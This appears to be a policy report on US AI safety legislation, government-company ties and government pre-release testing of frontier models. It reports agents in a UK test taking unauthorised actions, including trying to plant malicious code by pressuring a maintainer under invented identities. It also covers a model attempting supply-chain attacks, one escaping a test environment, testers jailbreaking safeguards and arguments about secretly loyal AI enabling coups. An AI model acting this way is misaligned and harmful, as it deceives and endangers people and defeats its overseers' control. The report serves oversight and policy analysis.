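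Who has to comply depends on how a proposal defines its scope. Warner's bill text on the U.S. Senate (2026) website covers any model that shows, or "could be modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, which a small company could not easily rule out for its own model. By contrast, a framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would apply only to developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research and development. The objection that regulation favours large firms has some force against the bill's definition but very little against Anthropic's, which exempts almost all smaller developers.

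The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies mainly on private auditors. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the larger draft it came from as the most serious bipartisan effort so far. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four definitions of a "critical safety incident" require no actual harm. These three cover unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, and loss of control over a model. But the article finds that the government could act only on large events, so officials would learn of many dangers they could not stop.

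Another bipartisan House bill would require a kill switch, which its supporters compare to the brakes on a car (Rep. Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). The bill deals with models that misbehave in use and would do little to settle who may examine them before release.

Senate negotiators came closest to what Beyer wanted. In mid-September they were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan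 moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

In Semafor's assessment, only a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance of passing before 2027. The bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

### Anthropic's draft and its court test

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to have legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill the company had been showing members of Congress. Many safety advocates found the bill much weaker than they had expected.

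Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to include more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

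The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

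This procedure answers several objections to preclearance. A company could contest the evidence, which Koopman says it cannot do with the NSA's benchmark. An official who disliked a company would have to persuade a judge to block its release. Anthropic had an obvious interest in such protection after the export controls in June.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving a model on the market. This is an imbalance, but perhaps not a decisive one, because Commerce would already have had to show a danger of mass injury or enormous damage.

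The word "imminent" seems a bigger problem. Testers might find in September that a model due out in October can write working attacks on water plant controllers. They usually could not show who would misuse it or when, and the company would reply that its filters catch such requests. Commerce would then have to prove that somebody would soon get past the filters. Most findings from capability evaluations would not meet that standard, including some that would worry any reasonable engineer.

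The evaluators would also be weaker than under the FRONTIER Act. They would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves and be paid by the company they were checking, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the least demanding audits. Commerce could not set standards for them, and the draft would override some state laws. Hashim nevertheless thought the draft's rules on company security and loss of control were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

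Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company would rewrite its draft bill's wording on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply in which he also said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted to see in law.

### Facts and values in the dispute

Evidence could narrow some of these disagreements, including the one over how much harm a delay would do. The British institute's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months gives a rough idea of the lead over Chinese developers, who make the strongest open models. A 30-day wait would take up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. The loss would grow with each release if the company needed customers' money or feedback from one model to build the next, but not if it could train the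 next model during the review. Developers have records that could show which is the case.

How often companies would ignore a bad result is also a question of fact. Sacks assumed that they were cooperating, while Beyer and the September letter assumed that cooperation would fail when it became expensive. A public list of the testers' recommendations, showing which ones companies followed, would test both assumptions. EO 14409 does not require such a list.

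Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information, because people weigh risks differently. Suppose everyone accepts that a month's delay costs the public $200 million in lost benefits, and that an immediate release carries a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster that the delay would prevent. The expected loss from the disaster is $100 million, so someone who compares only the two sums will release the model. Someone else may hold it back because they want to pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they buy insurance.

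People also disagree about who should make the final decision on a release. Some would rather leave a dangerous decision to a private company than let officials control a tool for producing speech. Others think a company has no right to impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it, however good its judgement.

Deciding who should bear the burden of proof involves both facts and values. Hassett's standard would keep a model off the market until somebody had shown it to be safe, while Anthropic's would allow its release unless Commerce had shown that serious harm was imminent. Tests of a new model are often inconclusive, and in those cases Hassett's standard would block the release and Anthropic's would allow it.

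## The case against close ties between states and AI companies

Hassett and Anthropic disagree about the burden of proof, but both assume that government officials will judge powerful models. Other critics object to the close ties this creates between officials and AI companies. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, a June 2026 report written with the peace organisation PAX, describes the technology and arms industries as fusing into a new military-industrial complex and attributes mass surveillance to the same technologies.

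Critics of close ties between states and AI companies usually raise several objections together. They argue that testing draws the companies into military work and that early access gives a government too much power over its own people. They also fear that officials and companies will stop checking each other, and that agencies will use the models to violate people's rights.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. A pacifist may oppose selling models even to an army that obeys the courts. Someone else may want a well-equipped army but fear a president who controls the only copy of the best model. The remedies can also conflict. A government that buys from many companies depends less on any one of them but brings more of them into military work.

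### Does testing lead to weapons work?

A high score on a hacking test shows what criminals could do with a model, and also what an intelligence agency could do with it. Testing requires cleared staff, secure computers and a working relationship with the developer, all of which an agency also needs to use the model. NSM-25 covered both testing and adoption. One of its aims was to "galvanize" the government's adoption of AI for national security, according to *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* (Miller and Lennett, 2024).

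Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, focus on the word "safety". Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. They point out that in traditional engineering, a safety claim refers to a particular use and a threshold of acceptable risk. For instance, at the strictest of four standard levels, a protective system may fail no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered this kind of analysis, thought technologists should calculate the risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept.

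Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies still use the vocabulary of safety but have dropped the thresholds that went with it. A commander who hears that a model passed its safety tests may trust it with work nobody tested it for. For example, a model could refuse every question about biological weapons and still mistranslate an intercepted phone call in Arabic. Khlaaf and West say that Israeli forces have used general-purpose models on such intercepts when identifying targets in Gaza, despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic.

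*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) criticised the policy debate for focusing on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglecting surveillance and targeting, for which armed forces were already using AI. That criticism still largely holds. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) notes that the tests companies rely on before selling a model do not cover international law or support for military decisions. NSM-25 and EO 14409 left the same gap in the American government's testing.

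Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that military AI may need to be kept entirely separate from commercial models. They think models built for one military purpose do better at it than general ones. That now looks wrong for hacking, because Mythos Preview's ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Separation would therefore mean giving up some capability, though a critic who worries most about wrongly chosen targets might gladly accept that.

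Khlaaf and West's main evidence that testing leads to military use is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to develop a way of evaluating AI models for defence. It ended with the creation of an office for "rapid user-centric experimentation". But Lima was a military body that studied military uses from the start. It shows that an evaluation team can turn into a deployment team, but it is weak evidence that a civilian institute testing models before public release would do the same.

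However, the Pentagon has also hired AI companies that had no announced testing agreement with the American institute. In July 2025 it hired OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to build prototypes from their models, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). At that point the institute had announced agreements only with OpenAI and Anthropic. Armed forces can also learn what a model does by buying an ordinary subscription.

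Four companies are too few to settle the question, and a test might affect how an agency uses a model even if it does not affect the purchase. Procurement files would be better evidence. If they showed that agencies chose models because of results from pre-release safety tests, the critics would have a strong case. If companies that refuse such tests win the same contracts just as quickly, testing is probably not how companies get military work.

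Even then, the complaint about the word "safety" would stand, because a commander can misread a company's test as easily as a government's. AI Now Institute has publicised Khlaaf's argument that Anthropic's nuclear filter is "security theater" because a model that was never trained on nuclear secrets has none to reveal. It has also publicised West's call for "robust pre-deployment testing". These critics want separate tests for each military use and thresholds that the public has helped set.

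### From exclusive access to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the most careful argument about concentrated power. The argument concerns AI systems that are more broadly capable than people.

1. Anyone who wants to seize a country and then run it needs the help of many people, including soldiers, police officers and civil servants. Some of them may refuse, and this protects democracies.
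2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's work.
3. A small group could control that AI in at least three ways. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with systems loyal only to that person. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that pass the army's security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few senior people in a company or government could keep for themselves superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.
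4. Courts, legislatures and rivals without comparable systems might not notice the plot, or be able to stop it.
5. A very small group, or a single person, could therefore take power even in an established democracy.

The second step is the most speculative, because replacing an army requires both models that can plan and machines that can use force. A group with exclusive access could begin without such machines, using a large lead in hacking and persuasion to weaken its opponents while most soldiers and officials were still human.

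A government that sees a model 30 days early gains little if the model is only slightly better than the last one. But if AI speeds up its own development enough, a month's lead could be worth as much as a year's lead is now. The danger also grows if the government keeps a model that the developer never releases. EO 14409 gives early access to the executive branch but guarantees nothing to Congress or the courts.

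Davidson and colleagues call for safeguards rather than for governments to stay away from AI companies. They want developers to adopt and enforce rules against misuse, including misuse by their own leaders and by officials, to audit their systems for secret loyalties, and to share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for the official use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

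Some of this requires more access for outsiders, since a tester who can only question a model may miss a hidden loyalty.

NSPM-11 partly fits these proposals because it tells agencies to buy from several companies. It also bars companies from disabling or secretly altering systems that agencies depend on. This would make it harder for a company's leaders to turn the army's software against the state, but it would also stop a company from switching off a model that a president was using to stay in power illegally. Whether one thinks the clause makes a coup less likely therefore depends on whether one distrusts company leaders or presidents more.

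A common reply to this argument is that refusing the state access leaves the same power with private firms. Companies use their best models internally before anyone else sees them, so their executives already have the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues, and voters cannot remove those executives as they can a president. This reply is strong against people who want the state kept out entirely, but weaker against those who object to giving access to only one branch of government, because an executive branch with the best model would also have police and an army, which a company does not.

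Sharing access with a congressional office and independent auditors would address both worries better. It would also expose a dangerous hacking model to more people, which raises the risk of theft. Perhaps the auditors could examine such a model in a secure facility without taking a copy.

A less dramatic form of the same argument does not depend on superhuman AI. Watching millions of people has always required a large staff, and a model that reads messages and matches location records reduces the number needed. Khlaaf and colleagues worry that commercial models trained on personal data could connect that data with surveillance systems and target lists. If agencies can do ten times as much, a legislature with one overworked oversight committee will not become any better at supervising them.

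If Davidson and colleagues are right, there would be warning signs before a coup. One would be a growing gap between the models the executive uses and those available to Congress, the courts and the public. Another would be agencies removing the human approvals now required to carry out an order for an arrest or a strike. Their claim would look weaker if the gap stayed at a few weeks and access logs, checked by someone outside the executive, showed only testing and repair work.

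### Do officials and companies stop checking each other?

Capture happens when an official meant to judge a company serves its interests instead, often without any bribe. In AI the main cause would be officials' dependence on the company's knowledge. Toh and Ayoub, writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describe a 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link with Silicon Valley. The unit had asked contractors to fill in worksheets about the ethics and reliability of their systems, but they tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The review found that the Pentagon lacked the staff or tools to check compliance and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

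People also move between government and technology companies. A former senior director of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025. A few months earlier, the Army had made four technology executives, including one from OpenAI and one from Meta, reserve lieutenant colonels to advise on its use of AI. The under secretary promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and to stay out of most decisions affecting the company, and the Army said the four executives would have no part in its contracts.

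The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that some AI developers made large donations to Trump or projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. It also notes that Sacks had left his White House post two months before he persuaded Trump to postpone EO 14409.

All this shows that companies have influence and opportunities, but it doesn't show capture. For that, critics would need cases in which officials had good evidence against a product and approved it anyway. Toh and Ayoub's lobbying figures are also less alarming when compared with an ordinary arms manufacturer's. Palantir, a data analysis company with large military contracts, spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about twice as much as in 2020, while Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million.

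The second half of the claim is that companies that depend on government contracts stop resisting the state. Anthropic is a counterexample, because it refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance even after the Pentagon threatened its business. The Pentagon also showed independence from a major supplier when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. But the episode could make other companies more obedient, especially since the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors.

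NSPM-11 increases that pressure. Section 3(b) directs the national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year, for example to continue a "test and evaluation" arrangement, but must report it to two of the President's advisers within 30 days. The agency may then keep testing the company's models, but only under a temporary waiver that the White House monitors.

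*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, gives a good answer to the worry about dependence. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the government already relies on models it did not build and cannot replicate, so it has to find ways to trust them. It can buy from several companies so that none becomes indispensable, and run its own tests so that it doesn't have to take a company's word. On this view, early access counters capture, because officials who never examine a model know only what its maker tells them.

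Nguyen's answer works well for faults in a particular product, because an agency with its own test results and three possible suppliers can reject a bad model. It works less well for industry-wide rules, because all three suppliers may lobby for the same lenient ones. Buying from several companies also doesn't protect a company that says no to the agency, since the agency can go to another.

Records of what testers advised would help to show whether capture has occurred. If officials were as likely to report serious faults in the models of large military suppliers as in those of other companies, and their superiors acted on both, that would be strong evidence against it. To test whether contracts influence the companies, researchers could compare each company's usage rules before and after its first large contract. Privacy International reports that companies have abandoned their own ethical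 and legal red lines, but competition or a change of political mood could have the same effect, so the comparison would have to include companies without contracts.

### Civil liberties under the two memoranda

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) appeared four days after Trump signed NSPM-11. EPIC, a privacy organisation, had three main objections. Trump had rescinded NSM-25 without replacing its accompanying framework, which banned some uses of AI and required extra precautions for others. The new memorandum told agencies to respect constitutional rights but gave them little guidance on how to do so. It referred to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although many of these protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

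The wording about citizens cannot take away anyone's constitutional rights, as EPIC itself points out. The same clause of NSPM-11 requires agencies to follow the Constitution in general. But an official who writes a compliance checklist from the memorandum might ask only whether a system affects citizens, and a permanent resident would have to discover the omission and go to court.

Klare reads the June directives more favourably, as a step towards caution, and counts the memorandum's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" as a restraint that Trump's earlier directives lacked. But the ban forbids only what agencies already had no authority to do. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data from commercial brokers. If the government's lawyers consider such purchases lawful, the ban does not cover them, no matter how much more a model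 can now learn from the data. Nguyen accepts that the memorandum leaves open who decides what is lawful, and wants Congress to write the ban into law.

NSM-25 was a weaker safeguard than EPIC's comparison suggests. Before Biden signed it, a civil society letter on the website of the Brennan Center (2024) warned that agencies had never meaningfully tested many of their national security programmes for effectiveness. On the day NSM-25 came out, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology said it relied too much on agencies to police themselves (Miller, 2024, *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*).

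Toh and Ayoub explain that, under the old rules, an agency's chief AI officer could waive the precautions for a high-impact use if they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Each waiver lasted a year, but the officer could renew it indefinitely. Agencies had no duty to report their compliance to Congress or to an outside oversight board, and the memorandum contained no instructions for compensating people they had harmed.

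The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, writing for Just Security, gave Biden's officials credit for requiring classified tests of hacking ability. But Deeks described AI inside the security agencies as a "double black box", because outsiders cannot see what the agency does and often nobody can see how the algorithm works. That problem existed under NSM-25 and continues under NSPM-11.

Defenders of NSPM-11 can also say that EPIC judged it too early. Section 3(c) required a new policy on the use of AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, within 90 days, by 3 September. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and Nguyen's co-author, saw more continuity than change between the two memoranda and approved of holding commanders responsible. But he doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out such a policy. Relying on the chain of command offers little protection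 if the people at the top do not accept limits from Congress or the courts.

Of the four claims, this one has the least to do with early access. An agency can violate someone's privacy with a model already on sale, so denying it unreleased models would protect very few people. Private companies would still hold much of the personal data, and the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, does not bind them. Rules on what agencies may do with any model would help more, as would testing models for their ability to profile people. EO 14409 does not mention that subject, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*.

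Inspectors general could find out how much rescinding NSM-25 mattered. They have the clearance to list the uses that its framework banned or restricted and see which ones agencies began after 5 June. They could also count the waivers that agencies granted under the old rules. If agencies routinely waived the precautions, the public lost little when NSM-25 was rescinded. But if NSM-25 had kept agencies from intrusive uses that they then began, EPIC was right about what the public lost.

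## What government tests have found and what they changed

Government testers in both countries have found weaknesses that the companies' own checks missed, and engineers fixed many of them, in one case within a day. No published case shows a company postponing a launch because of what a government tester found. Both institutes keep some results private, so there may be cases that outsiders don't know about.

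### The joint tests of 2024

The American and British institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024, before Anthropic released it on 22 October. They looked at its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and at how well its safeguards held up. For many tasks they ran the model as an agent, giving it a goal and software tools and letting it choose each step based on the result of the last.

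A rushed tester can easily make a model look weaker than it is. To avoid this, staff at US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI first ran a practice set of tasks and checked the results for signs that a confusing prompt or a faulty tool was holding the model back. They fixed those problems before running the full set (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They described their access as limited, without saying how many days they had, and expected ordinary users to get more out of the model than the testers had.

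The two institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December 2024, but this time they did not test its safeguards. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the early version they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. It also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the testers built workarounds. Hacking experts from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of the American tests and assessed how realistic the tasks were and how useful the model would be for real attacks. The security agencies were already helping with civilian tests 18 months before EO 14409.

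The testers compared each model with others already available. The last column gives the best score among those.

| Model | Test | Score | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK: hacking tasks at apprentice level | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US: improving an AI model, where 100% is the best human result | 57% | 48% |
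| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |
| o1 | US: 40 public hacking challenges, ten attempts at each | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK: hacking tasks at apprentice level, ten attempts | 46% | 46% |
| o1 | UK: hacking tasks for technical non-experts, ten attempts | 79% | 90% |

Some of these differences are tiny. In the first row, Sonnet solved 13 challenges and the best older model solved 14, and NIST warned that such gaps might fall within the margin of error. The comparison still matters for a release decision because holding back a new model prevents very little if criminals can already use an equally good one. Neither model was far enough ahead of its rivals at hacking to make a strong case for delay.

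In biology, Sonnet mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice questions about research tasks. When the American testers gave it software for working with DNA and protein sequences, it beat the experts on questions about those sequences. Customers can also connect such software to the model, so testing the model alone would have understated what people could do with it. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

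American testers got past the version of the safeguards they were given in most cases, using jailbreaks that were already public, and British testers got past it routinely. The institutes shared their findings with Anthropic before the launch. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic released the model on schedule, and NIST's summary mentions no repair or delay. Other companies' models had the same weakness, which probably made it easier to accept, since no one company had much reason to hold back alone.

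OpenAI also received early findings before it released o1. The institutes had not asked for any changes and reported none resulting from the findings. Both technical reports state that the results do not indicate whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release", but Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* lists the joint test alongside the company's own safety work, so a reader could easily mistake it for an endorsement.

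The 2024 tests may also have added little to what the companies could have learned alone. Anthropic could have run the 40 public hacking challenges itself. The British set added more, because 32 of its 47 challenges were private, so no developer could have trained a model on them.

### Faults that companies repaired in 2025

Better evidence came in September 2025, when both companies described a year of work with the institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects. In one, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. Early access helped CAISI staff learn how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version.

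Government testers found two flaws in an OpenAI agent that could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but they later combined the flaws with a way of misleading the AI model, and this attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

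This is the clearest published case of government testers finding something a company had missed. It is weaker evidence for testing before release, because the product was already public when CAISI attacked it. Early access helped the testers understand the system sooner, but they made the discovery because they were allowed to keep testing after release.

In the other project, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until after the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product's configuration, correct how it enforced its policies and retrain some of its filters. Other testers, inside and outside the company, spent more than 5,000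 hours on the same safeguards.

By the end of testing, UK AISI considered OpenAI's safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find a general way around them, but only with sophisticated techniques, and their attempts triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before that user succeeded.

Anthropic had both institutes test several versions of the filters that guard its Claude models, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The institutes found weaknesses before and after the launches. Anthropic patched some of these individually, but one revealed a more general problem that led the company to restructure its safeguards. At the time of writing, it was still using another recent finding to improve them. Anthropic stayed in daily contact with the testers during the most important phases and thought that long collaboration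 had uncovered more complex faults than a single evaluation would.

The testers had advantages that criminals lack. OpenAI turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, and Anthropic showed the testers how its filters scored each attempt. Some faults would have been much harder to find from outside, so the number of reports overstates how many attacks the repairs prevented. But criminals can keep trying for as long as a product is on sale.

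These accounts also come from the companies, which had a strong incentive to describe a success. NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI's work had led to "concrete security improvements", but neither company published a list of the advice it had rejected.

Safeguards improved over this period. UK AISI's December 2025 report, summarised in CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, found that testers could still get round every system's safeguards, but that finding a general bypass no longer took just minutes. The institutes probably deserve some of the credit, though companies were also improving their defences for their own reasons.

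None of the repairs the companies described required delaying a launch, so they provide no evidence about what would happen if UK AISI advised a company to wait three months.

### Mythos Preview and the newest tests

By 2026 the hacking tests had become much harder. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute then tested it on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

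Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It could not complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation involving industrial equipment, and got stuck in a part of the network that resembled ordinary office systems. Nobody defended the simulated networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

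UK AISI later described this as a test before deployment but did not say how long it had to run it. Mythos Preview is the only model among these cases that its developer kept off general sale, but no public evidence shows that the British result influenced that decision. The result was still a useful check on a company with a commercial interest in advertising its model's power.

Models with similar scores were not released in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and Epoch AI notes that sceptics of the alarm over Mythos pointed to GPT-5.5's equal performance on a range of hacking benchmarks. OpenAI still made GPT-5.5 publicly available. Each company's decision depended on how it judged its safeguards and risks as well as on what its model could do.

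Tests can also affect government work that doesn't involve the AI companies. UK AISI passes its findings on hacking to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses on their defences. AISI says its work with AI companies has two purposes, to inform governments and to help the companies strengthen their systems.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a British test in July 2026. Staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, after giving them open internet access and turning off the developers' filters against hacking. The unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of those runs. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found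 no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible, and nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. But an agent also went beyond its task in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

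Anthropic was already offering Mythos 5 by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so the test of that model, at least, did not come before release. The main documented changes were to the institute's methods. It now requires staff to justify any internet access, is adding monitoring that can stop an agent during a test, and checks that tasks have a legitimate solution. It also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. Anthropic planned its own assessment of the Mythos 5 transcripts.

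The most recent major case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classes it as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI says it reached this finding through its own investigation. The company released the model with stronger safeguards and added monitoring for bad behaviour whenever the model uses tools.

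OpenAI also reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised limits. But on 28 September, UK AISI reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other programs rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings may be correct, because OpenAI counted serious misbehaviour of many kinds across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, while UK AISI looked at one kind of attack. A model can improve on average while getting worse in one respect, and outside testers are more likely to look for such exceptions.

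The British result came out 25 days after launch, too late for customers to consider it before they started using Astra. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests also found gaps in monitoring. No published account connects these results to a delay or withdrawal.

### Tests that need no permission

Government testers do not need a company's cooperation to examine an open-weight model, since anyone can download it. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on cloud servers it set up itself. CAISI could choose its own tests and publish whatever it found without worrying that DeepSeek would refuse access to the next model.

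DeepSeek's figures made V4 Pro look about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind. The results depended heavily on the test.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions (public) | 96% | 90% |
| Mathematics competition problems (public) | 100% | 97% |
| Rewriting software in another language (non-public) | 78% | 44% |
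| Abstract reasoning (partly private) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges selected by CAISI | 71% | 32% |

This may be because developers tune their models for well-known public tests, or because the questions end up in the training data. Public tests may also have become too easy to distinguish good models from slightly better ones. Whatever the reason, an independent tester with private questions learned something that was not in the developer's own report.

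CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. These steps reduced the concern that an American office might want to show an American lead. The British findings on hacking are also fairly close to CAISI's. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older on short tasks, but did worse than a closed model seven months older on The Last Ones.

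UK AISI also found that one long run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run the weaker model about 70 times for the price of one run with the stronger one, which a ranking by ability alone does not show. The safeguards on these open models did little to stop the testers. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but asking again usually worked.

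In July the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at a more useful time, before its weights were released. Moonshot had put the model online on 16 July and planned to release the weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on the 23rd. Without the weights, the testers had to use the model as Moonshot hosted it, which limited them to a selection of hacking tests.

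Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing exploits for 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. None of Kimi K3's exploits achieved the most serious result, which is letting attackers run code of their choice. The strongest models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

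That last finding would have been a reason to delay the irreversible release of the weights. The institutes had no say over the release, and Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reports. Representative Ro Khanna wrote in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) that in August Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and onto the open internet. The July assessment had focused on hacking ability and did not warn of this.

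Testers who work without a developer's permission can publish blunt comparisons but have little influence over the developer. The people who can act on the results are mostly buyers and defenders. One reason Senator Budd's office gave for letting CAISI keep publishing was that its earlier work on DeepSeek's security weaknesses had helped businesses decide which models to avoid.

### What "more than 40 evaluations" shows

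NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, which shows that testing had become regular work and that developers had trusted CAISI with unreleased models. If the count began with the first agreements in August 2024, CAISI completed about two evaluations a month.

The number does not show how many evaluations took place before release. NIST's previous sentence mentions tests before release, assessments afterwards and other research, and "such" could refer to all of them. One model may account for several evaluations. The total may also include Chinese open-weight models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested after its release in November 2025.

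Outsiders also can't tell from CAISI's count what its tests found or whether companies followed its advice. To judge the effect on releases, they would need to know when each test began, how long it lasted, what CAISI recommended and what the company changed before launch. The British total has the same problem. UK AISI had evaluated more than 30 models by December 2025 but had mostly shared the results with government and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

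### When releases come faster than reviews

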